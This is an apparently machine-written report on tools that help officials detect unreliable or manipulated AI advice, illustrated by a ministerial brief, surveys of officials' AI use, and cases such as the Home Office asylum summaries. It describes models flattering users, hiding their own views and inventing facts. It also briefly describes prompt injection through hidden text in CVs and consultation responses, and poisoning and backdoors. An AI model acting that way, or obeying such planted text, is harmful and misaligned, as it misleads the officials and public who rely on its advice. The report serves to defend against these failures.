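# Tools that help officials detect unreliable or manipulated AI advice

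## How AI advice reaches a decision-maker, and where it can go wrong

AI advice is any summary, analysis, option or recommendation from an AI system that a person uses to make a decision. Ministers, civil servants, analysts and military staff now get most of this advice from large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text in reply to a request. The advice may be wrong by accident, or someone may have manipulated it. Researchers, companies and governments have developed methods for detecting both problems, from asking a question twice to examining a model's internal workings in a laboratory.

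When an AI system gives advice, a person still makes the decision, whereas in automated decision-making the system's output takes effect by itself, as when software rejects a benefit claim that no official has looked at. Advice can easily become automated decision-making in practice. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) gives the fictional example of Sarah, a hiring manager whose software scores job applications. Her employer requires her to check every score before she draws up a shortlist, but the scores and the reasons given for them sound plausible, so she changes none. The software's scores then determine who gets an interview, although officially it only advises her.

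### A brief on its way to the minister

Suppose a housing minister asks on a Monday whether the government should extend a home-insulation grant to private landlords, and wants an answer by Wednesday night. In Britain, officials would answer in a document called a submission. It typically explains why the minister must decide, sets out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends one, according to *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The evidence usually goes in an annex.

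The adviser writing the brief opens the department's approved AI assistant, uploads an evaluation of the existing grant and types a request, or prompt. In an example from the Australian Treasury's *Prompting tips* (2025), the user tells the system to respond as a policy adviser to a minister and asks for a one-page brief with page references to the uploaded report. Britain has similar guidance. The technology minister Ian Murray said in a written answer in June 2026 that it covers draft ministerial submissions and that officials must read the draft through and verify its sources (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers*, 2026).

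The model works from more text than the adviser typed. The supplier or the department has placed standing instructions, called a system prompt, before her question, and a search component may add passages from her files, a departmental library or the web. The model then generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha explain in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) that it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce a different brief the second time. The probabilities come from the model's training text, so the brief will largely omit whatever that text lacked.

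The adviser edits the draft and sends it up. In the Australian state of Victoria, a senior executive usually approves the brief and presents it, according to the Victorian Public Sector Commission's *How to brief your minister*. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* describes a "sign-off gauntlet" for most British submissions before they get near private office, the officials who manage the minister's papers. Summaries pile up along the way. David Davis, Brexit secretary from 2016 to 2018, complained to the Institute for Government of receiving a five- or ten-page document with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note from his private secretary. An AI summary adds another layer near the bottom of the pile, where the minister is least likely to look.

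### Where the advice can fail

The model itself can hallucinate, which means it produces a plausible statement that is false or has no support in its sources. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They trace such errors to two causes. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday that appeared only once in its training text from anything else. The researchers show that after the first stage of training, a model should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of such facts that appeared exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appeared once, for example, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. The second cause is how developers grade models.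 Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score, and training for high scores encourages it.

In the insulation brief, the danger is therefore in details such as a take-up figure from one obscure regional pilot. A wrong figure can read just as smoothly as a correct one, and the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* points out that spotting the error takes knowledge of the field, which an adviser new to housing may not have.

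A second weakness is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) says earlier work defined it as going along with the user even when the user is illogical or factually wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't require a factual error, and also counts cases where the model affirms the user instead of using independent judgement or making a needed correction. The wider definition suits policy advice better, since many of a minister's questions have no factually correct answer.

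In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tested whether context in the kind of prompt an official might write changes a model's advice. In one test, a model had to answer emails from two German politicians' offices and say which position on AI regulation the evidence better supported. It favoured strong regulation when answering the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, and caution about sweeping rules when answering the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked for an evidence-based answer, and the model reported medium confidence both times. The emails also voiced opposite worries, so the politicians' names alone may not explain the reversal, and AlgorithmWatch found other cases where similar changes had no such effect. But official guidance often encourages people to add this sort of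 context. An adviser who types "the minister is keen on this, summarise the evidence that landlords would take up the grant" steers the model towards a favourable answer by stating the minister's preference and asking only for supporting evidence.

Some sensitivity to context is useful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to a claim when the prompt describes its source as reliable, and more often side with such a source against the user. A good human adviser would do the same. But models can also weigh sources in odd ways. AlgorithmWatch had a model rate the same pro-nuclear argument with different sources named in the prompt. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when credited to a university economics institute and 0.58 when credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model explained that the foundation was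 an implausible source for such a view. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously because an opponent had conceded it.

The supplier also shapes advice, through training and standing instructions. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six current models. They first made each model pick a side, then asked it for help with the same question as a user leaning one way and as a user leaning the other. On public policy, three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen) mostly backed the side the user favoured. Grok 4.6 tended towards the side it had picked. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six could argue either side at full strength when asked, so the researchers attributed the differences to training, whether deliberate or not.

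Across all topics, 85% of the replies that argued against the user's position did not disclose that the model had its own view. Two departments with different suppliers could therefore send the same prompt and get briefs that lean in different directions, with nothing in the text to indicate this. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because Pradhan and colleagues used a single English template for each kind of request and had other models score the replies.

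Outsiders can change an AI system's behaviour by hiding instructions in a document or web page that it reads, which is called prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. This works because a language model predicts each token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and material to be processed. He thinks the problem may never go away completely, and warns against filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. In the insulation case, a landlords' association could use a line of white text in its consultation response to instruct any AI system summarising the document to call the grant popular with tenants.

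Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data, or in the sources it retrieves from, so that its answers change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) gives the early example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and became abusive after users sent it abusive messages. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model's behaviour changes only when a particular trigger is present.

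The people who receive AI advice can also misjudge it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead an official to accept a finding despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because she assumed the system would have caught it. Researchers call accepting wrong AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and a minister can do either. The UK Government Communications toolkit includes a hypothetical case in which an analyst, Nithya, has to write an urgent briefing on a policy she barely knows. She pastes in AI text after a quick check for obvious errors, and colleagues cite it before anyone discovers that it is inaccurate.

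The clearance chain exists partly to stop this. Senior officials and ministers typically ask how the policy team reached its conclusion. The Institute for Government notes that this questioning both controls quality and brings out the trade-offs. It is much less effective if the person answering never worked through the argument. The toolkit adds that human checking needs time, expertise and the standing to object. A deputy director with eleven submissions to clear before six o'clock is short of time, even if she has the expertise and standing.

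### Unreliable, manipulated, or true and still misleading

Advice is unreliable when it is wrong, incomplete or unstable though nobody intended it to mislead. It is manipulated when someone, or the AI system itself, has shaped it to move the user towards a conclusion by misleading means. A forceful recommendation made openly is not manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness, with rational persuasion by honest argument. *CogManip* (2026) counts concealing facts and invoking false authority among the methods of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also requires the dishonesty to be deliberate.

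That last condition is hard for an official to apply, because a statistic the AI invented and one that someone planted can look identical. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) had the same trouble with politicians. OSR's *A new definition* explains that the regulator found speakers' intentions too difficult and subjective to judge, so it now compares the statement with the wider evidence. An official can start by doing the same with AI advice. Intent still matters for what she does next, because an accidental error needs correcting, but a planted one also casts doubt on every other brief that drew on the same document or model.

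The OSR definition also covers statements that are accurate but misleading. If interest rates fell between March and April but remained higher than in January, "rates fell from March to April" is correct, but "rates are falling" could mislead. The insulation brief might truthfully report that heating bills dropped in most of the insulated homes but omit that many of the landlords then raised the rent. It might give the cost per home, which sounds small, but not the total. Fact-checking each sentence would reveal no errors, so a reader could find the problem only by knowing what the draft omitted or finding a second account that includes it.

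### The tools and their two kinds of error

The available tools fall into five families:

- To check the answer itself, an official repeats or rewords the question, or changes one detail that should not matter, such as the minister's party (a swap test), and sees whether the answer holds.
- For a comparison across models, she puts the question to a second system, in the hope that it will not share the first one's mistakes.
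- In source tracing, she follows each claim back to the document it came from and establishes that document's provenance, meaning who produced it and how it has changed.
- In a model audit, specialists examine the model as a whole for bias, hidden aims or backdoors.
- Aids to judgement, among them warnings, confidence markings and structured debate, help the reader to notice when advice needs a harder look.

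Any detection tool can miss faults or raise false alarms over sound advice, and both errors matter. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a department produces 200 AI-assisted briefs a month, ten of which contain a serious fault. A tool that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound briefs will raise 27 alarms, of which eight are real and 19 are false. With fewer than a third of the alarms real, the adviser who reviews them may stop opening them after a few weeks. The tool also misses two faulty briefs, and the next person to read them may be less careful than if there had been no check. A stricter tool would catch more faults but raise more false alarms.

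False alarms are especially likely on contested questions. Two models may disagree about a policy such as a landlord grant because someone has tampered with one of them, or because reasonable people disagree about it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Surveys, interviews and public records can show how many officials use AI and for what, as far as people report it accurately, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the advice. Case reports establish that a particular failure happened and sometimes who noticed it. They cannot give a failure rate, because a faulty brief that nobody catches goes unreported. Theory can show when a second adviser ought to help, given assumptions about what each adviser knows and wants, but those assumptions may not hold in a real ministry.

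Tests on models allow controlled comparison, because researchers can change one word, hold the rest fixed, and repeat the test a thousand times. They measure what the model produces, but not whether it would mislead an experienced official. Experiments with people address that directly, though many record only the person's final choice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three steps: doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly, so a warning that made people suspicious without changing their choice could appear to have had no effect. Those studies used tasks such as car purchases, trivia quizzes and medical diagnosis, and none was set in a ministry. Deployment records come from real offices and can show whether staff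 kept using a tool after the trial ended, but they seldom include a comparable office that didn't have the tool.

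## What surveys, interviews and public records show about officials' use of AI

Many public employees use AI at work, though the published figures depend heavily on whom pollsters asked and how they worded the question. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, written for the polling company Gallup, Makridis reports that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, and 21% used it daily or several times a week. Gallup had found 28% using it at all in the second quarter of 2024 and 17% a year earlier. The 21% is a better guide to routine use, because the 43% includes people who used AI only a few times a year. Gallup's autumn workforce survey reached more than 22,000 workers, according to O'Brien and Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press, but Makridis doesn't report how many of them worked in the public sector, or how many of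 those were involved in policy.

Use has grown since then. By the second quarter of 2026, 52% of all US workers used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Through late 2025, the share of public employees using AI had stayed close to that of private employees (43% against 41%), so it has probably risen too.

The European figures are older. In early 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, surveyed public-sector managers in seven EU countries. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% were using ChatGPT or a similar tool in their work and another 44% planned to. A British survey from about the same time, *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024), found that 45% of 938 professionals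 in education, health, social work and emergency services were aware of generative AI use, a looser measure than whether they used it themselves.

The most detailed recent survey comes from Japan, where the government began a trial in May 2026 to give about 180,000 officials access to a chat system called Gennai. The Digital Agency, which runs Gennai, collected 6,439 replies to an online questionnaire between 21 August and 18 September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) that just under half of the respondents used Gennai at least once a week, including 669 who used it nearly every day. Another 1,687 hardly used it, 325 had registered but never used it, and 1,349 had not registered.

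Fewer than 4% of the officials in the trial replied to the survey, and those who did may be keener on the system, or more annoyed by it, than their colleagues. Only about 30 respondents held posts at deputy director-general level or above, so the survey has much better coverage of the people who write briefs than of the people who read them.

Computer logs avoid the weaknesses of self-reporting. Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁, 2025) counted more than 65,000 uses of Gennai by about 950 of its 1,200 staff between May and July 2025, or roughly 70 each. But such a count can't show whether anyone read the answers carefully or checked them.

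### What officials use AI for, and how they say they check it

When the Digital Agency asked users how Gennai had improved their work, 1,498 said they could produce a first draft faster, 1,088 said they could pick up specialist knowledge faster in areas where they had little experience, and 1,059 said they could now extract what they needed from documents too long to read. The last two uses are the riskiest because the official knows too little about the subject or the document to catch a mistake.

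Mikalef and colleagues found similar uses in Europe. They held 31 interviews between March and November 2025 in eight administrations, including the city of Helsinki, Germany's development ministry, the Greek presidency of the government and the European Commission's digital department. Interviewees consistently said AI helped most with briefs, notes and emails, especially under a tight deadline. Some also used it to generate alternatives and test ideas, which brings AI closer to the substance of a recommendation.

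The interviewees said they treated the output as something to check, because it could be inaccurate or miss the context. But a project manager who sometimes ran out of ideas for an email let the AI write the whole thing, and a data scientist described having become very dependent on it, "more so than I'd like to admit". Mikalef and colleagues had chosen people with experience of generative AI projects, who probably know its faults better than the average official. The researchers recorded what people said about checking but did not watch them do it or test whether they caught errors.

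Low trust doesn't stop people from using AI. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a survey of 130 Scottish public-sector staff by the magazine Futurescot, in which AI was in everyday use but trust in it averaged 4.5 out of 10. The average score doesn't show whether sceptical users check every claim or only use AI for work that seems unimportant.

The Japanese survey comes closer to measuring reliability. Of the 3,078 weekly users, 949, or about 31%, said they had received answers whose accuracy or reliability was poor. A larger group, 1,136, reported no particular trouble. The 31% is the share of users who noticed a poor answer and remembered it when they filled in the questionnaire. It is not an error rate or the share of users who received a poor answer, because officials who never check answers will report no problems.

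### A choice of models

Some governments now offer their staff several models in one place, which in principle makes it easy to get a second opinion. The clearest example is USAi, a platform that the US General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing and property agency, launched in August 2025. Its website uses the abbreviation "SI" instead of "AI". US government pages now use "SI" for "super intelligence", but GSA's *Buy SI* applies it to ordinary products such as ChatGPT Enterprise, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

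USAi offers models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. A user can give several of them the same prompt and compare the replies to help identify which model "performs best" for a task such as analysing a document or drafting a letter, but the user has to decide what "best" means. USAi's description of the tool mentions no feature that marks contradictions between the replies, traces a claim to its source or warns that all the models may have made the same mistake.

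Suppose an adviser asks two models for the take-up rate in a home-insulation pilot, and one gives 12% and the other 19%. Either at least one figure is wrong or the figures measure different things, and she has to check the evaluation to find out. If both models give 12%, the comparison gives her no reason to check, even if the true figure is 19%. If she is comparing the answers only to pick the better-written paragraph, she might not notice when the figures differ.

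GSA runs three evaluations of its own before it adds a model, an official told FedScoop at the launch of USAi (*GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*). One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, another tests how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail. Agency administrators can see the evaluation data, with criteria that include cost, speed and sensitivity to bias. The data helps an agency choose a model, but an adviser can't use it to check whether a particular answer is correct.

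The US military has its own platform, GenAI.mil. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that the platform was due to add ChatGPT in early July 2026, and that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon's digital and AI office to provide access to more models. Adding a model lets staff put their questions to another system, but it does not give them a tool for comparing the answers.

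Japan's Gennai also lets officials choose between models. In February 2026 its chat function had four, according to デジタル庁's *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧* (2026), a list of its applications. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude and the fourth was Amazon's Nova Lite. Comparing two versions of Claude is a weaker check than comparing models from different developers, because systems from one developer are likely to share training material and therefore mistakes. The government is adding Japanese models, which could make the choice more varied, though its stated aim is to avoid excessive dependence on any one supplier or underlying model, according to a cabinet plan of July 2026 quoted in デジタル庁's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026).

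Many officials elsewhere have a single approved assistant. AlgorithmWatch reports that Switzerland built its GovGPT on Meta's LLaMA model, Britain's Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants, and the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini. A British official who wants a second opinion from a different model may therefore have to ask a colleague in another department.

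None of these surveys, interviews or platform descriptions documents an official asking a second model to check the first one's answer. The European interviewees did compare the features of their official tools with those of commercial ones. One called the official tool "basically a ChatGPT clone", and a policy officer complained that it could do less than commercial products. Dave Shive, GSA's chief information officer, gave FedScoop a similar reason for offering several models: "they all have different strengths and weaknesses". Officials may well cross-check without it being recorded, since the published results of these surveys include no question about it. Adding one to the next Gennai survey, planned for around January 2027, could begin to show whether they do.

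### What ministers ask

Surveys rarely reach ministers, and the best evidence of how they use AI comes from freedom-of-information requests. In Britain, *New Scientist* magazine used one to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch reviewed the release and counted seven fairly simple questions. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on, what digital inclusion means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. His own officials could have briefed him on the last question. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", so outsiders cannot tell how typical the seven were.

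AlgorithmWatch made a similar request in Germany, asking for the AI prompts that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, digital minister Karsten Wildberger and research minister Dorothee Bär had entered in their official capacities. The digital ministry answered that Wildberger had not used AI chatbots as minister, and the research ministry gave a similar answer about Bär. The Chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its account, but Merz had described in a speech how an AI tool offered specific wording for one of his government's pension plans.

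Wildberger told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, Claude in particular, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the result and starts again, usually four or five times.

Both statements can be true if the ministry does not count this as official use. AlgorithmWatch objects that a digital minister's thoughts shape his ministry's decisions, which is hard to dispute. If other governments define official use as the German ministry does, a request for official prompts will return nothing, however much a minister relies on AI.

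His method also doesn't test the advice, because each new answer builds on what he has already told the model, and a sycophantic model can move a little closer to his view in every round. To test the advice, he would have to ask the question again in a new conversation without giving his own view, or ask someone who had not seen the first answer.

### What intelligence decision-makers wanted to know

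Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned a study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how analysts should present readers with "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models.

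The study ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and included interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also included an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented election-security crisis, using assessments based on the fictitious output of a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories. The officials knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful than usual. A classifier's output also differs from the fluent prose that a minister's adviser now gets from a chatbot, and the models have changed greatly since the study.

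The decision-makers wanted a high level of assurance about an AI system's performance and security before acting on its output. They were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify that something had happened than to determine why. They were also more willing to trust a finding when non-AI sources whose reasoning they could follow supported it. None of these studies has more direct evidence that officials cross-check AI advice. Hughes and colleagues noted that corroborating an output by hand could use up the time the AI had saved.

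The decision-makers' knowledge of AI varied greatly. The study therefore recommended that analysts keep the main assessment readable for everyone and give figures on a system's performance and limits to those who ask. It called for standard wording for caveats about AI and guidance on when an assessment should mention AI at all. It also proposed a review of analysts' training needs, basic training for decision-makers, and short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. Its most ambitious proposal was a formal accreditation programme that would require AI systems to meet minimum standards for robustness, security and transparency and to carry a record of known biases.

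The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the study in a joint foreword, but the foreword does not commit them to any of these steps. There is little public evidence of what either body did with the recommendations. The study excluded attacks on AI systems and tampering with them, so it did not address in detail the officials' demand for assurance about security.

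### Undeclared use and unrecorded errors

Official figures miss an unknown amount of AI use, because many officials use tools that their employer didn't provide, which researchers call shadow use. *GenAI in the shadows*, by Boucher, Tangi and colleagues, found that much of the use that the European managers reported in the 2024 survey was on their own initiative and outside any organisational policy. A data scientist told Mikalef and colleagues that such "grey area use" was probably "very significant". In Japan, 994 of the 3,361 officials who seldom or never used Gennai said they regularly used another AI service instead. The answers don't show whether their ministries had approved those services.

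Officials may also hide their use of AI because they don't know the rules. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a questionnaire that American public workers completed before an AI course. Among those who had never used generative AI, 19% were unsure whether their employer allowed it. People who use it despite the same doubt have a good reason not to say so, even in a survey.

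Public registers are incomplete in other ways. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025, five times the total for 2023. Agencies compile the lists themselves, and some offices are unsure what to include. The inventories also omit any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed. For high-impact uses, agencies must describe how they test and monitor the system, but the entries for more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information.

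The definition of high-impact AI matters particularly for advice. In 2024 the strictest reporting rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. For 2025 the government narrowed them to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for one. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their higher-risk label between the two years, including systems that help sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency gave the new wording as its reason. An AI-written summary that an official reads alongside three other papers may influence her decision without being its principal basis, in which case the agency no longer has to report how it tested the system.

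By the end of 2025 every Japanese ministry had begun to use generative AI, and together they reported no "risk cases", according to デジタル庁's *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026). The following summer, 949 Gennai users said they had received inaccurate or unreliable answers. The two results cover different periods and may both be accurate, since an official who spots a bad answer and deletes it has no incident to report. To measure harm, researchers would have to check a sample of AI-assisted briefs against their sources and trace the errors through to the decisions. None of these surveys, interviews or registers included such a check.

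## Documented failures in government, and who found them

Experts at the British Home Office compared samples of AI-generated summaries of asylum interviews with the documents behind them, and some of the results are public. Few public bodies have done this. Caseworkers use the summaries when they decide whether someone may stay in Britain as a refugee. Other failures came to light less systematically. In two cases, somebody realised that an official document mentioned something that did not exist, a football match in one and a book in the other.

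### The Home Office's asylum tools

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it into a short document for the caseworker. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers questions about the claimant's country from the department's country reports. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

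The Home Office piloted the summaries in two of its decision-making units between May and October 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases without a summary.

That precaution makes the rest of the pilot harder to interpret. Caseworkers with a summary got through a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than colleagues without one. When assessors later reviewed a sample of decisions, the two groups did about equally well, and none of the faults recorded concerned the tool. But the caseworkers had used only summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the result may not hold for unfiltered ones. Even with the filter, 23% of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey, or about six people,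 were not fully confident in the summaries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites the news outlet Context as reporting that half of the caseworkers trying out the tool complained of errors in what it told them. The Home Office's published evaluation does not include that result.

All asylum caseworkers got the policy search tool from July 2025 and the summarisation tool from April 2026. Specialists no longer read every summary. Open Rights Group, with the MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, used parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests to find out what had replaced that check. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office experts reviewed 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22% of them. A second review covered 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the 203.

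Open Rights Group put the share of summaries that experts checked at 0.3%. This figure is less certain than the failure rate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, shows the calculation, which uses the department's average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months. But the tool went live only on 27 April, and a case handled in a given month need not produce a new summary. The borders inspector, John Tuckett (2026), reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the entire queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, the experts checked 1%.

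The pilot's check kept faulty summaries away from caseworkers. Either share is far too small to do that, but it is enough to estimate how often summaries fail. If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the first-review failure rate for all summaries is probably between 16% and 28%, however many there were.

This rate and the pilot's 9% come from tests that measured different things, though Open Rights Group describes this rate as significantly higher. In the pilot, missing information was enough for a summary to be removed. Since the rollout, according to a freedom-of-information reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if the experts judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. A summary that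 omitted a claimant's account of torture could pass if the rest was accurate and the expert still found it useful. The published figures of 139 passes and 45 failures also leave 19 of the 203 unexplained.

The Home Office argues that a bad summary should do no harm, because nobody can use the tool to decide a claim. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told MPs in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer of 28 April, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and that regular quality checks test whether they considered every document. A week earlier, Norris had said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the methods used in the pilots. None of the caseworkers interviewed during the pilot felt that a summary had influenced a decision.

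Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That may be too strong, since someone who already knows the outline of a case could read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and caseworkers did describe the summary as a refresher. The pilot did not measure how much of the transcript they read.

Caseworkers were short of time. In a survey that Tuckett's inspectorate ran in summer 2025, 84% said senior managers prioritised quantity over quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. The quality checks that Norris cited also cover few decisions, as the department aims to sample only 2%. Inspectors found that 54% of the decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office put the figure at 62%. The target was 75%. These results predate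 the summarisation tool's rollout, so the tool did not cause them, but the department was already struggling to catch its own mistakes when it introduced the tool.

Page references would make the summaries much easier to check. A caseworker who read that a claimant was arrested in March could turn straight to the answer where she said so. The designers left references out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. References would not reveal an omission, though. The claimant is best placed to spot one, but the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it uses AI, and Illingworth reports that they never see the summary.

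The policy search tool gets even less scrutiny. Norris said in April 2026 that expert testing was continuing, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that it had stopped. Tuckett found that the tool's reliability "varied". His inspectors also found that staff had misused general-purpose chatbots, including Copilot and ChatGPT, in asylum interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with these instances.

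Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. None of the published documents traces a wrong asylum decision to a faulty summary, or describes any attempt since the rollout to look for such a case.

### Clinical notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patient information. A clinician can paste in details of a visit, ask for a note and copy the reply into the patient's record, where it may affect later diagnosis and treatment.

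The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, began looking into this in October 2025. Three months later it issued an early warning, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from these tools. It published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising information.

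The inspectors then searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence that the chatbots caused no errors, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not tell which notes a chatbot had written. A patient-safety manager may file an incident according to what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, without knowing that AI was involved.

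The inspectors found a risk but no harmed patient, and they did not measure how often the VA's chatbots make mistakes. They cited a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, who found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes. Of those hallucinations, 44% were serious, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Serious hallucinations and serious omissions therefore each occurred at a rate of about 0.6 to 0.7%. The VA's rates could be higher or lower because its staff write their own prompts, which nobody tests centrally.

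The VA already had a stricter procedure for a very similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. The department was piloting the tool and had classed it as high-impact, so it had to be tested before deployment and monitored afterwards. The VA did not class the chatbots as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job. VA leaders likened the chatbots to search engines. The VA Office of Inspector General called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds links to existing pages while a chatbot composes new text. One leader said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", and the inspectors acknowledged that this matched a White House instruction to cut unnecessary bureaucracy.

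A label on each AI-written note would let the department compare a sample of the notes with what happened at the appointments, and trace other notes from the same prompt when one turned out to be wrong. The VA accepted the recommendations, the first only in principle, and set April 2027 as its target. It also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. The inspectors had themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, and checked its output against the originals before publishing.

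### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police recommended barring all supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from its Europa League match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham, on 6 November 2025. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that Microsoft Copilot had made up.

It is unclear who first noticed the failure. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* reported in January 2026 that the police had not published the intelligence report, although MPs had quoted from it. Journalists were certainly questioning the intelligence within weeks of the match, since a Home Office (2025) letter to the chief constable, Craig Guildford, referred to the coverage on 24 November.

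Finding out that AI was responsible took longer. Guildford at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to a Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He corrected this on 12 January 2026, more than nine weeks after the match. A note in the report giving the source of each claim would have revealed the use of AI in minutes.

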